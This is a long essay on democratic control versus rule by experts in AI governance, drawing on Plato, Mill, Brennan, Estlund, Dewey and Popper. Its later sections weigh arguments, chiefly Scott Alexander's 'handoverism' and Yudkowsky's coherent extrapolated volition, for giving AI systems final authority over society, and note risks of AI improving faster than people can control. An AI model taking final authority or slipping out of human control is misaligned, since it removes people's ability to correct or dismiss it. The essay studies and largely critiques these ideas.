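# The "Safest Hands Are Our Own" Argument: Democratic Control and Rule by the Competent in AI Governance

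## What the argument says and who could hold the last word

"The safest hands are still our own" is a line from the 2016 superhero film *Captain America: Civil War*. It expresses a view often held by people with a dangerous power, that they are its safest keepers and outside control would make things worse. This view matters in practice in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), where a few private companies train the most capable systems. People often pair it with a second argument, that human judgment is too unreliable to have the last word and authority should pass to experts or to AI systems. Both ideas are older than computers. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and the political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for rule by a minority whose claim to rule rests on knowledge and virtue and who do not answer to the ruled.

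The film's heroes, the Avengers, are a private team with superhuman abilities. According to the plot summary on Fandom's *Captain America: Civil War* page, they stop the theft of a biological weapon in Lagos, but one of them diverts an explosion into a building and kills several aid workers. In response, 117 states sign an agreement to put the team under United Nations oversight, as Salon's *The Sokovia Accords wouldn't work* (2016) recounts. Steve Rogers (Captain America) refuses to sign. In dialogue reproduced by TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, he argues that signing would shift the blame for the team's actions onto others, that the people who run the UN have agendas that change, and that a panel might send the team to the wrong place or keep it from the right one. Tony Stark, a former arms manufacturer, wants to sign. He says changing one's agenda can be good, because he stopped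 making weapons once he saw what they did in the wrong hands. Rogers replies that Stark chose to stop, and that signing would take such choices away. Their colleague James Rhodes calls this attitude "dangerously arrogant".

Stark's change of heart supports both sides. Rogers takes it as proof that someone who holds power can correct himself, but it also shows how long that person can go wrong first. Film Comment's *Deep Focus* suggests that Stark may accept supervision because he has come to doubt his own judgment.

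Steve Saideman, a political scientist who studies the oversight of armies, discussed the film in Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blogging* (2016). He shares Rogers's distrust of the panel, and recalls that a UN official in Bosnia denied requests for air support while Srebrenica was under attack. He still thinks the Avengers need an overseer. A committee could review operations afterwards and fit the penalty to what the team did, whereas under the film's agreement the team needs permission for every mission and anyone who disobeys is jailed. The same point applies to any dangerous power, since a bad proposal for oversight is a reason to look for a better one, not to give up on oversight. However, review after the fact works only if the first mistake is survivable.

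The line is used here as a label for a position, but it is ambiguous. When Rogers speaks, "our own" means the Avengers, the people who hold the power. An AI executive who took the same line would mean the company. In both cases it is an argument against outside control. But "our own" can also mean people at large, which makes the line a demand that the public keep control of AI, and therefore of the companies that make it. Daly (2026) makes this second kind of case in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, arguing that those who depend on schools, employers and public agencies deserve a voice in where AI belongs.

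People who talk about keeping AI in human hands often don't make clear which reading they intend. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in November 2026 that he wants "people to have the agency over the future" (Mills 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). That rules out government by machines but doesn't specify which people should have the agency. If a single company's board controlled every powerful AI system, humans would be in charge, but nearly all of them would have no say.

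### The two arguments, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the safest-hands argument runs like this:

1. A dangerous power exists or soon will, and somebody is going to hold it. (Factual.)
2. Its present holders understand it better, and would use it more carefully, than any outsider who might control them. (Factual.)
3. When the holders make mistakes, they will notice and correct them at least as reliably as an outside controller would. (Factual.)
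4. Whoever would use a dangerous power most safely has a right to hold it free of outside control. (Moral.)
5. Therefore the present holders should keep the power, and no outsider should control them.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attributes something close to the first two premises to the technology industry: superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is inevitable, and only its makers can keep humanity safe from it. This is a critic's summary and may not match what executives believe. It does show how much the argument depends on premise 1, because a society that could decide nobody should build superintelligence would not have to choose the safest builder. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes this objection, arguing that a legitimate democratic process for AI would have to begin by deciding whether to build it at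 all.

Someone can reject premise 4 and still accept the others. The ITWeb column *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* accepts that the industry's technical expertise is relevant to policy but denies that it entitles the industry to set the terms.

The argument from flawed judgment needs more steps than its usual short form suggests:

1. Ordinary human judgment is unreliable on matters where mistakes are very costly. (Factual.)
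2. Some more competent person, body or machine would decide those matters better. (Factual.)
3. People can tell which one it is before they give it authority. (Factual.)
4. If they choose wrongly they can still correct the choice, or else the errors will be so rare and slight that correction hardly matters. (Factual.)
5. Whoever decides better has a right to decide. (Moral.)
6. Therefore final authority should pass to the more competent decider.

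Mills reports that proponents point to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. This is a good argument about driving. Researchers can count crashes, nearly everyone wants fewer of them, and a regulator can withdraw a car that does badly, so the example supplies evidence for all four factual premises. Government has no equivalent of the crash count, because people disagree about what a good outcome is and many of the most important decisions happen only once. On premise 3, Teslo (2026) doubts in *Handing over humanity* that anyone could establish that a vastly superior AI was benevolent.

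Factual and moral premises call for different replies, and one speaker may give both. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did so in November 2026 when he denied a report that he favoured giving up human control. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his post in full. His factual objection is that he doubts autocracy decides better and faster than democracy, which he says its advocates have claimed for millennia. His moral objection is that even if they were right, society should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". No measurement of anyone's competence could refute this second objection, and he applies the same reasoning to government by AI.

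Defenders of rule by the competent do have an answer, because the moral premise looks much more plausible when survival is at stake. Teslo describes an AI developer who told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was still much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die. Someone who believes those are the options will give self-determination less weight than Amodei does, though whether they are the options is again a factual question.

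The two arguments also conflict. If human judgment is unreliable, so is the judgment of the people who run AI companies, which casts doubt on premise 2 of the safest-hands argument. An executive who wants to use both arguments has to explain why he is an exception. By itself, people's bad judgment is also no more a reason to transfer power than to set up a system of checks. Stark, if Film Comment reads him correctly, concluded in favour of checks.

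### Delegating a task and giving up the last word

Final authority is the power to overrule every other decision-maker on a matter and to take back whatever one has delegated. Whoever holds it can leave the daily work to others. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the station has delegated the driving, and the car may drive far better than she could. She still has final authority because she chose the station, can change her mind on the way, and can take the bus tomorrow. Now suppose the car chooses the destination because it has an excellent record of choosing, and keeps the doors locked until it arrives. The passenger has then given up final authority, even though the car drives as well as before.

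The same thing can happen to a city gradually. If a council allows only automated cars on its roads, it can later repeal the rule, and voters can replace the council. After thirty years, the council would still have the legal power to repeal the rule, but it could hardly use that power because nobody would have learned to drive. A handover, the transfer of society's major decisions from people to AI systems, could therefore be gradual as well as sudden.

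Amodei's post relies on the same distinction, separating AI "running the world", which he rejects, from AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which he calls his view mixed. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds these two questions increasingly hard to keep apart. One of Amodei's own examples, building the next generation of AI systems, shows why. It is a specific task, but he warns that if AI does it too autonomously, AI may improve faster than people can control. By delegating that task, people could lose the ability to take back any of the others.

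Human oversight is one of several terms that are easy to confuse with final authority. It means that people can inspect, correct or stop an AI system. Mills quotes Anthropic's assurance that it trains Claude, its AI model, not to undermine human oversight. If the training works, some human being can stop Claude, but that does not determine who can stop Anthropic.

Accountability requires both a duty to explain one's decisions to others and the power of those others to impose consequences, including removal. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 because it recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, but gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. If he describes the accord correctly, the companies took on duties without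 becoming accountable to the public for them.

Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well. A usurper who governs competently still lacks it. Technocracy, finally, is government in which experts decide because of their technical knowledge. A ministry full of engineers is not a technocracy in this sense if a minister who answers to voters can overrule them.

### Five candidates

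Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Decides?*, ranks the possible holders of the last word by how many people they include: one AI, a few laboratories, one capital, two capitals, or billions of people. Sorting them by their basis for claiming authority is more useful for testing the two arguments, and gives five candidates: companies, expert bodies, elected governments, the public acting directly, and AI systems.

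**Companies** already possess the technology. Industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Daly cites. Companies also know their systems best and can act quickly. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, grants that voluntary company measures often move faster than regulation, but lists three weaknesses: firms may lack incentives to consider effects on the rest of society, competition may push them to compromise on safety, and they may have no legitimacy to decide for whole populations. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a harder line. It argues that a plan to prevent a catastrophe is not a real plan if a company chief can veto it. On that view, expertise in building AI does not entitle companies to decide whether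 to keep building it.

**Expert bodies** claim authority because they have knowledge and no commercial stake. In the United States, the classic case for them came from supporters of *Chevron* deference, a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* summarises their argument that agencies know more about technical subjects than judges do and respond faster than Congress. Even under *Chevron*, Congress could rewrite the statute, so agencies had wide discretion but not final authority. The UK's AI Security Institute is a different kind of expert body, which tests AI models. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body with access to assess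 it, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, and within a week it published a warning that the model could break into critical infrastructure. Such a warning can inform a decision that others make.

**Elected governments** claim authority from votes and can enforce it through law. Critics worry about their competence, their speed, and the risk of abuse. In a CBS interview quoted by Obsolete, Amodei said a single government could misuse AI as easily as a single company. He suggested some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he thought would take years to build.

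Many proposals mix these three. Altman told OpenAI staff about three possible futures for the control of advanced AI, according to a report in The Information relayed by Inc. Russia. In the first, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency audits AI systems and tracks the use of computing power, which requires states, including China, to cooperate. In the second, the large laboratories join or work under a single organisation, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that supplies models to member countries. In the third, a single developer uses self-improving AI to gain so much economic power that it cuts its rivals off from computing resources. Altman reportedly mentioned the third for completeness. It is the only one in which a company would plainly have the last word over the others.

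**The public acting directly** would decide by referendum or through a mini-public, a group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, who study a question and give a considered judgment. Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, points out that nobody held a referendum on putting these systems into billions of lives. Daly's experience counts against treating users' choice of products as a kind of vote, because she could decide which stories to read without knowing why they had appeared in front of her. Choosing among products also gives users no authority over which ones are offered. Being consulted isn't enough either if the body that asks can ignore the answer.

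**AI systems** are the newest candidate, and their claim rests on competence alone. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were the ones they intended. She asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Unlike the other four candidates, an AI system able to do the work itself might not depend on people who can resign, strike or refuse to obey. Companies, agencies and governments do depend on such people, and this has limited even rulers whom nobody could vote out.

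## Philosophical arguments for rule by the competent, and the replies

People who favour rule by the competent point out that passengers don't vote on how to land an aircraft and nobody chooses a surgeon by lot. They ask why government, which can do far more damage than a bad surgeon, should work differently. They disagree about how much power to take from everyone else. Plato would take all of it. John Stuart Mill would leave almost everyone a vote and give some people several, and Jason Brennan, a contemporary American philosopher, would take the vote away from people who fail a test. An objection that defeats Plato's proposal may therefore not apply to Brennan's.

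### Plato's pilot

In *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates compare a badly governed city to a ship. The captain, whom most readers take to represent the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is a little deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the captain, throw their rivals overboard and call anyone who helps them take control an able seaman. They dismiss the one person who has studied the stars, winds and seasons as a useless star-gazer.

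Much of this is a complaint about how people win power. Taking the helm and steering are different skills, and the sailors value only the first. Socrates later compares the popular teachers of his day to the keeper of a large beast, who learns what soothes and angers it and calls this wisdom. A modern party that tests its slogans on focus groups could face the same criticism.

Skill in navigation doesn't settle which port a ship should sail to. Plato thought philosophers knew what a government should aim at as well as how to govern. On his account, they alone see an unchanging pattern of goodness and justice, which they can copy into the laws. He also expected this knowledge to make them trustworthy, because someone whose desires are all directed at truth has little desire left for money or bodily pleasure.

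Robert Dahl disputed both claims in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), extending his earlier argument about nuclear weapons. He argued that important public decisions need moral judgment as well as technical knowledge, and that specialist training doesn't make anyone a better judge of how much risk a society should run or which good it should give up for another. He also argued that knowledge doesn't guarantee virtue, since a guardian may understand what the public needs and still prefer his own interests, and is more likely to act on them if nobody can remove him.

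Plato's text gives Dahl some support. A young listener, Adeimantus, objects that most people who pursue philosophy into maturity turn out to be strange or even rogues, and that even the best become useless. Socrates agrees, but he blames cities for refusing to use the best, and bad surroundings for corrupting many of the others. He adds that the most gifted minds become the worst when badly educated. A city that selects its guardians for ability is therefore choosing from the people who could harm it most, and its safety depends on an education that nobody has yet shown to work.

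Socrates also says that a true ruler shouldn't have to beg people to accept him. The sick go to the physician's door, and those who need governing should go to whoever can govern. But the comparison works against him, because a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent and not from her expertise, as the American political philosopher David Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. A patient can also leave. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise alone can provide one.

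Dahl also replies to Plato that a people can delegate many decisions and still keep final authority, much as a shipowner who can't navigate can hire and dismiss a captain. But the owner must be able to tell a good captain from a bad one, and the later defenders of competent rule doubt that voters can make that judgment.

### Mill's extra votes

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argues that nearly everyone should have a vote but that some votes should count for more than others. Suppose two people with a joint interest in some business disagree and can't both have their way. Mill asks whether it is a greater injustice for the better judgment to yield to the worse or for the worse to yield to the better. He admits that nobody can say which of two individuals is wiser, but he thinks large groups can be roughly ranked. In his view, denying someone any voice is an insult,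 but only a fool would take offence at more weight being given to someone who understands the subject better.

The details are dated. Mill would give two or more votes to employers, foremen, bankers, merchants, members of the professions and university graduates, perhaps only after three years in the occupation, to deter people from taking a job just for the vote. He accepted wealth as a criterion only as a temporary measure, because he thought chance had too much to do with who gets rich. Anyone, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. His absolute condition was that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else combined.

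Mill set that limit because he distrusted anyone with unchecked power, including the educated. Rulers who cannot be resisted, whether one person, a few or the many, no longer have to give reasons. He wanted every class to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". His proposal is harder to answer than Plato's because his educated voters could not govern alone, so most of Dahl's objections to guardians who answer to nobody do not apply to them.

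Estlund's objection does apply. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critical discussion of his work, sets out the argument he opposes: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that an elite knows more of them. Estlund thinks neither denial settles the matter, and he rejects the inference that those who know the answers should therefore rule.

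Estlund explained why in *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics. "I'm right about what the law should be" does not imply "therefore I should rule" unless one adds the premise that whoever knows best may force the rest to comply. Estlund tests this premise on Catholics. If it were true, their right to rule would depend only on whether they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, they could decide that for themselves. Replacing Catholics with economists does not improve the argument. Estlund holds that a claim to expertise justifies authority only if it is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, many of whom will be wrong but none of whose views are crazy or vicious. He conjectures that no ranking of citizens by political wisdom would meet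 this standard.

Mill accepted something close to this test, since he wanted less educated voters to understand the grounds for the ranking and see that they were just. But his ranking by occupation would probably fail it. He assumed that a banker is likely to be more intelligent than a tradesman because the banker manages larger and more complicated interests. A tradesman could grant this and still suspect that bankers as a class share mistaken or self-serving ideas about debt. Estlund extends this suspicion to educated people in general, who may share unmeasured biases that could do more harm than their education does good. When Caplan replied that his research controlled for race, class, gender and religion, Estlund answered that researchers now know to control for those factors, but there may be others they have yet to discover. He claims only that a reasonable citizen could suspect such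 biases, not that they exist.

This sets a low bar for objections, perhaps too low, because a reasonable citizen can find something to suspect in almost any arrangement. Mill, a reasonable man, objected to equal votes, so if one reasonable objection is enough to rule out a system, equal suffrage is ruled out too. Estlund can reply that equal votes need less justification because they don't require declaring anyone wiser than anyone else. This seems right, but it treats equality as the default, and Mill thought equal voting taught citizens the false lesson that ignorance is entitled to as much power as knowledge.

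### Brennan's incompetent jury

Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) starts with a criminal trial, avoiding the question of who deserves to rule. Brennan imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that none of these juries has any authority over the defendant, even if its verdict happens to be right. Nor would a jury gain that authority because most juries are careful, or because it was careful in its other cases.

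Brennan draws his competence principle from this, which holds that it is unjust to deprive people of life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions that are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or that are made by an incompetent or unreasonable body. Governments make such decisions all the time, and voters choose who runs the government. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, just as defendants have a right to a competent jury.

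Brennan's argument is particularly strong against people who defend the vote as a form of self-government. A vote also gives the voter a share of power over others, and Brennan denies that anyone has a basic right to that power. When a majority votes carelessly, some of the harm falls on children, resident foreigners and the minority who voted with care. A democrat who says that the people are entitled to make their own mistakes has to explain why they are entitled to make mistakes that harm children. One answer is to use constitutional rights to limit what majorities may do, and Brennan acknowledges this option. But excluding voters is also a problem on his own terms, because more people then live under decisions in which they had no vote.

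For evidence that voters are incompetent, Brennan relies on work by political scientists, economists and psychologists:

- Caplan compared the economic beliefs of ordinary Americans with those of economists and found that the public's errors run in consistent directions, so they don't cancel out.
- Scott Althaus estimated what Americans would want if they had the same demographic make-up but full political knowledge, and found that their preferences would differ systematically from the actual ones.
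- Andrew Healy and colleagues found that voters punish incumbents for bad weather.
- Diana Mutz studied the citizens who are most active in politics, whom Brennan, in his own words, describes as "cartoon ideologues".
- Drew Westen and colleagues documented motivated reasoning, in which people bend evidence towards the conclusion they want.

Brennan also argues that even intelligent voters can have good reason to stay ignorant. One vote almost never changes a result, so learning about the issues takes more effort than it is worth to a voter. *Against Democracy*, his 2016 book, sorts citizens into "hobbits", who know and care little about politics, "hooligans", who follow it as fans follow a team, and "vulcans", who reason from evidence. He thinks most people are hobbits or hooligans.

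The evidence makes it hard to believe that voters' errors average out. It gives weaker support to the claim that better-informed voters would choose better governments. Althaus's simulated public differs from the real one, but people with more knowledge may also have different interests and moral priorities, and statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers measured.

The 2011 paper proposes an examination, like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. *Against Democracy* adds other schemes. Citizens who pass a test could get extra votes, as Mill proposed. A lottery could pick a random group who would have to study the issues before voting. A council of the knowledgeable could veto laws without being able to make them. Or everyone could vote and take a short quiz, after which statisticians would weight the votes by knowledge while correcting for income,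 race and sex. These schemes vary greatly in how much power they take from ordinary voters, so an objection to the examination doesn't necessarily apply to the lottery.

Brennan says he does not commit Estlund's fallacy because he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. This defense is weaker than it seems, because once an exam has excluded some voters, the rest still choose a government for everybody, and their power over the people who failed still needs a justification.

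Brennan also argues that even if no examination would be acceptable to every reasonable person, and restricting the vote would therefore be unjust, it would be less unjust than universal suffrage. Existing democracies exclude seventeen-year-olds, some of whom would vote more competently than many adults, and few people think this a terrible wrong. He thinks an examination would be about as bad as a voting age, and that universal suffrage is closer to a policy of enforcing verdicts from juries that everyone knows to be incompetent.

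The comparison between a voter examination and a voting age is doubtful. An age limit treats everyone alike over a lifetime, whereas some adults would never pass an examination. Brennan answers that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort. He accepts that members of disadvantaged ethnic groups might fail more often, but says the fault would lie in the injustice that held them back, as it does when past oppression keeps people out of medical school. But voting, unlike admission to medical school, gives people a say in education budgets, so those who fail because their schools were bad would lose one of the main ways of getting better schools.

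Brennan's competence principle requires every single decision to be competent. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* objects that restricting the suffrage cannot guarantee this. People who pass an examination in economics can still vote out of prejudice or without thinking. Brennan can reply that they would do so less often. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about results and no longer an argument from each citizen's right.

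Brennan acknowledges that the results are uncertain. A party in power could use the examination to disenfranchise its opponents, and the countries that most need a good test are the least likely to run one well. He suggests trying the examination in one American state first, preferably a relatively uncorrupt one such as New Hampshire. He also concedes that the best existing governments are all democracies with universal adult suffrage.

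### Lippmann's outsiders and Dewey's shoe

The American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that an examination or any amount of schooling would produce competent voters. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) reports that of the 1.4 million people eligible to vote in Chicago's 1923 mayoral election, 900,000 registered and 723,000 voted. He does not blame those who stayed at home. Although following public affairs was most of his own work, he could not meet democratic theory's expectation that he have an opinion worth expressing on every question, and he had never met a president or a professor who could. He argues that a citizen with a job and children has no rule for deciding whether to study the Brooklyn subway or the Manchurian railway, and that by the time a school has taught the problems of the day, new ones have replaced them.

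Lippmann did not think this justified handing power to a superior class. He thought the important difference was between insiders, who deal with a matter and can understand it, and outsiders, who cannot. Nearly everyone is an insider on something and an outsider on almost everything else. "Competence exists only in relation to function", he wrote, and he remarked that excellent scientists and car manufacturers often talk nonsense about politics. By the same reasoning, an executive who knows how to build an AI system is mostly an outsider on what it will do to schools or labour markets. Lippmann gave the public the modest job of judging from the outside whether the people in charge are following a settled rule or their own arbitrary wishes, and supporting one side or the other accordingly.

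The philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as Lippmann. Dewey agreed that investigating public problems is work for experts, and that citizens only have to judge how the findings bear on their common concerns. But he argued that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve and acquire interests of their own. Elections help to prevent this because a party that wants a majority has to consult and persuade people first, and it learns what is wrong by doing so.

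Dewey also doubted that anyone could yet say how well the public could judge. While secrecy and propaganda keep the facts from people, their poor decisions are weak evidence of what they would do with better information. He also argued that if ordinary people were as ignorant, jealous and unstable as their critics said, they would hardly submit quietly to rule by intellectuals. This last argument applies only to rulers who need the public's cooperation.

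Dewey's shoe-wearer knows where the shoe pinches but may not know why. The voters in Healy's research who punished incumbents for bad weather had felt real harm but blamed someone who hadn't caused it. Some policies also hurt people who can't yet complain, as when a government lets a debt grow for thirty years. A defender of expert rule might add that experts can use surveys to learn where policies hurt people, without giving those people a vote. Dewey's answer is that the information must reach experts in a way that forces them to act on it. Ministers can ignore a survey, but they lose their jobs if they ignore an election result.

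### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

Thomas Christiano, a defender of democracy, concedes most of the point about ignorance. In a passage that Brennan quotes against other democrats, Christiano says it is hard to see how citizens could meet "even moderate standards" for beliefs about how to achieve their aims. They would need to learn an enormous amount of social science, and if everyone did, nobody would do the other work society depends on. His solution is a division of labour. Citizens choose society's aims and how to balance them, such as whether security matters more than growth, which doesn't require a degree in economics. Politicians, officials and experts then work out the means.

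This compromise is attractive and fairly close to how many people already think about government. It also answers Lippmann, because it requires much less of citizens. But aims and means can be separated only in simple cases. Suppose voters want both stable prices and low unemployment. A central bank setting an interest rate has to decide how many jobs to risk for slightly lower inflation. That is a choice between aims, but voters can't settle it in advance for every situation, so the bank's economists make it. Some means are also objectionable in themselves, however well they serve the aim.

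Brennan gives a related example when he discusses objections to his own examination. One candidate would weaken civil liberties but help the economy grow, and the other would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. Economists may be able to predict the recession, but they can't use economics to determine whether protecting the liberties is worth it. A voter who is sure that it is may not need any economics to choose between the candidates.

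Citizens who can't judge the means will also find it hard to tell whether experts are serving the public's aims or their own. Christiano relies on rivalry between experts, parties and associations, which gives them reason to expose one another's errors. A voter can follow an argument between specialists even if she could not have made it herself. This works better for some subjects than for others, and is weakest when all the specialists work for the same few employers.

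Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider a similar division for deciding which values AI systems should follow. They break the job into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing each one and combining them into a verdict. For example, the public could propose the reasons, and experts could add any the public missed or veto others. They suggest that neither a purely expert nor a purely democratic method may be enough. Weighing the reasons looks like the hardest step to assign. How much an AI system should value honesty when the truth would hurt someone is as much a question about aims as anything citizens decide, even though weighing reasons sounds technical.

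### Popper's change of question

Karl Popper thought the debate had gone wrong with Plato. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that people who ask "who should rule?" naturally answer "the best" or "the wisest", and then neglect what happens when they get somebody else. He wanted them to ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He valued democracy because it lets citizens remove their rulers without bloodshed.

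This defence requires less of voters than most. They have to notice, often enough, that things are going badly, and the prospect of losing office has to restrain the people in power. Voters don't have to understand policy or be good at picking leaders. The evidence about bad weather suggests that they sometimes dismiss a government that did nothing wrong. This is a real drawback, but a society can bear it much more easily than a terrible government that nobody can dismiss.

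Popper's argument is very strong against Plato's guardians but less decisive against Brennan, because voters who have passed an examination can also remove a government, possibly for better reasons. A ruling party could, however, neglect everyone who failed the test, since they could not vote against it, and if it controlled the test, it could make sure its critics failed. Popper's approach also assumes that a society will survive its rulers' mistakes long enough to replace them, which defenders of guardianship question when the stakes are very high.

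### If the guardians really are wiser

Suppose that people wiser than the public exist and are willing to govern. Which replies still apply depends on what they are wiser about. If they only have more technical knowledge, Dahl's point about moral judgment still applies, and so does Estlund's demand that they explain what gives them the right to rule. If they also have better moral judgment, Dahl's distinction between technical and moral knowledge no longer counts against them. His warning about virtue still does, because people can see what is right and fail to do it.

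Suppose the guardians are good as well as wise. Dewey's shoe argument is then much weaker, because it relies on the factual claim that experts would lose touch with ordinary needs, and sufficiently attentive guardians could prove that claim false. Popper's argument holds up better, because even good rulers grow old, change their minds under pressure and choose successors. A sensible person can trust the present government completely and still want the right to dismiss the next one. That right would be unnecessary only if the guardians were certain to stay wise and good forever.

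Estlund's demand for general acceptability counts against rule by guardians even if they are wiser, as long as reasonable people can doubt that they are. The objection would fail if that doubt could be removed. Brennan notes that no reasonable person could object to an examination if there were indisputable evidence that it tracked real competence. Steingrüber and Baum similarly hold that certainty about what ought to be done would justify authority, and that democratic methods are attractive partly because nobody has such certainty. Would-be guardians therefore have to be right and also show this to the people they want to rule, in a way that leaves no reasonable ground for doubt.

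*Authority and Expertise* grants that there is expertise in politics, and its reply doesn't rely on Estlund's acceptability test. It argues that an expert's authority is supposed to make up for the unreliability of the people who obey, so it is justified only if obeying doesn't leave them with much the same problem. Someone who judges policies badly, for instance, may also be bad at judging whom to obey, and could end up following a confident fraud. Making the true expert wiser doesn't solve this, because it doesn't improve the followers' judgment.

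Although Mill favored extra votes for the educated, he thought that having a share in power stimulates people's intelligence, because others have to reason with them to win their support. People who never decide anything important would lose this stimulus, however wisely their guardians chose, and would be less able to take over if the guardians failed.

Finally, wise people can do much of their governing through advice. If they can persuade the public, they don't need final authority, so their claim to it matters only when the public hears good advice and refuses it. On most subjects, a democrat can say that people are entitled to refuse. This is much harder to say when the refusal will kill people who had no vote, such as children or foreigners, and Brennan's complaint about majorities is strongest in such cases. The democrat can doubt that the guardians are right on this occasion, or can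 hold that self-government is worth even these deaths. If the guardians do know better, only the second reply is left, and the people who would die have not agreed to it.

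## Arguments for and against giving AI systems the final say

The old case for rule by the wise has revived because engineers might one day build a ruler without the faults of Plato's human guardians, who would tire, grow old and want things for themselves. Its supporters complain that legislators know little about most of what they vote on, take years over urgent problems, favour their friends and neglect harm that will arrive after the next election. A machine that understood more and had no interests of its own could do better on all of this. People who kept overruling it would then usually make things worse, and their mistakes about disease or war would cost lives.

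In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends "handoverism" as plausible. This is the view that people should put their own interests first, and that well-aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best. He rejects successionism, the belief that AI should replace people or override their interests. He sees the state as a service provider. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would use robots, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to legislators and presidents.

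Alexander asks readers to imagine the 2028 American election with four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10 on the ballot. The AI cannot lie, has no wants of its own, consults others where it is weak, and holds policy views closer to the reader's than any rival does. He admits that it is natural to look for a hidden flaw in the hypothetical, but he thinks a voter who accepts it has little reason to choose a politician. Bad government already kills people, and he expects that fifty more years of political decline would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation, so keeping humans in charge is also a gamble. However, the example assumes that voters know the AI is perfectly aligned, which is the hardest thing to find out.

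### What people would want if they knew more

An AI system with the final say needs a goal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, made the best-known proposal for one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a man who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but not get him the diamond he wanted.

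Yudkowsky extends this to everybody. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agreed, and would need less agreement to hold back than to act. He meant this as a starting point, not a permanent government. If people's improved wishes were against being governed this way, the machine would replace itself with whatever they preferred or shut down.

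The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the proposal at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Earlier generations held moral beliefs that later ones find appalling, and some of today's beliefs will probably appall future generations too. Engineers who built today's best moral beliefs into a very powerful machine might therefore make some terrible mistakes permanent. Bostrom thinks it safer to give the machine a method for finding out what to value. He also argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than people to hold true beliefs on most subjects, so people should defer to its opinion where they can. This is advice about whom to believe, and Estlund's objection still applies to anyone who takes it as a reason to obey. Bostrom leaves open whether people should review the machine's plans before it carries them out.

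Extrapolation works well for the diamond because the man would agree at once if someone opened both boxes, but it is much harder when the new knowledge would change the person. Suppose a machine tells a devout woman that she would give up her religion if she knew more. She can't check this, and she may not regard the woman who gave it up as a better version of herself. People's improved wishes might also conflict, or depend on the order in which they learned things. The machine would have to settle such questions before it could work out anyone's improved wishes, so its designers' choices would shape the result. Yudkowsky has since argued that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions, because nobody knows how to reliably give a machine this goal or any other.

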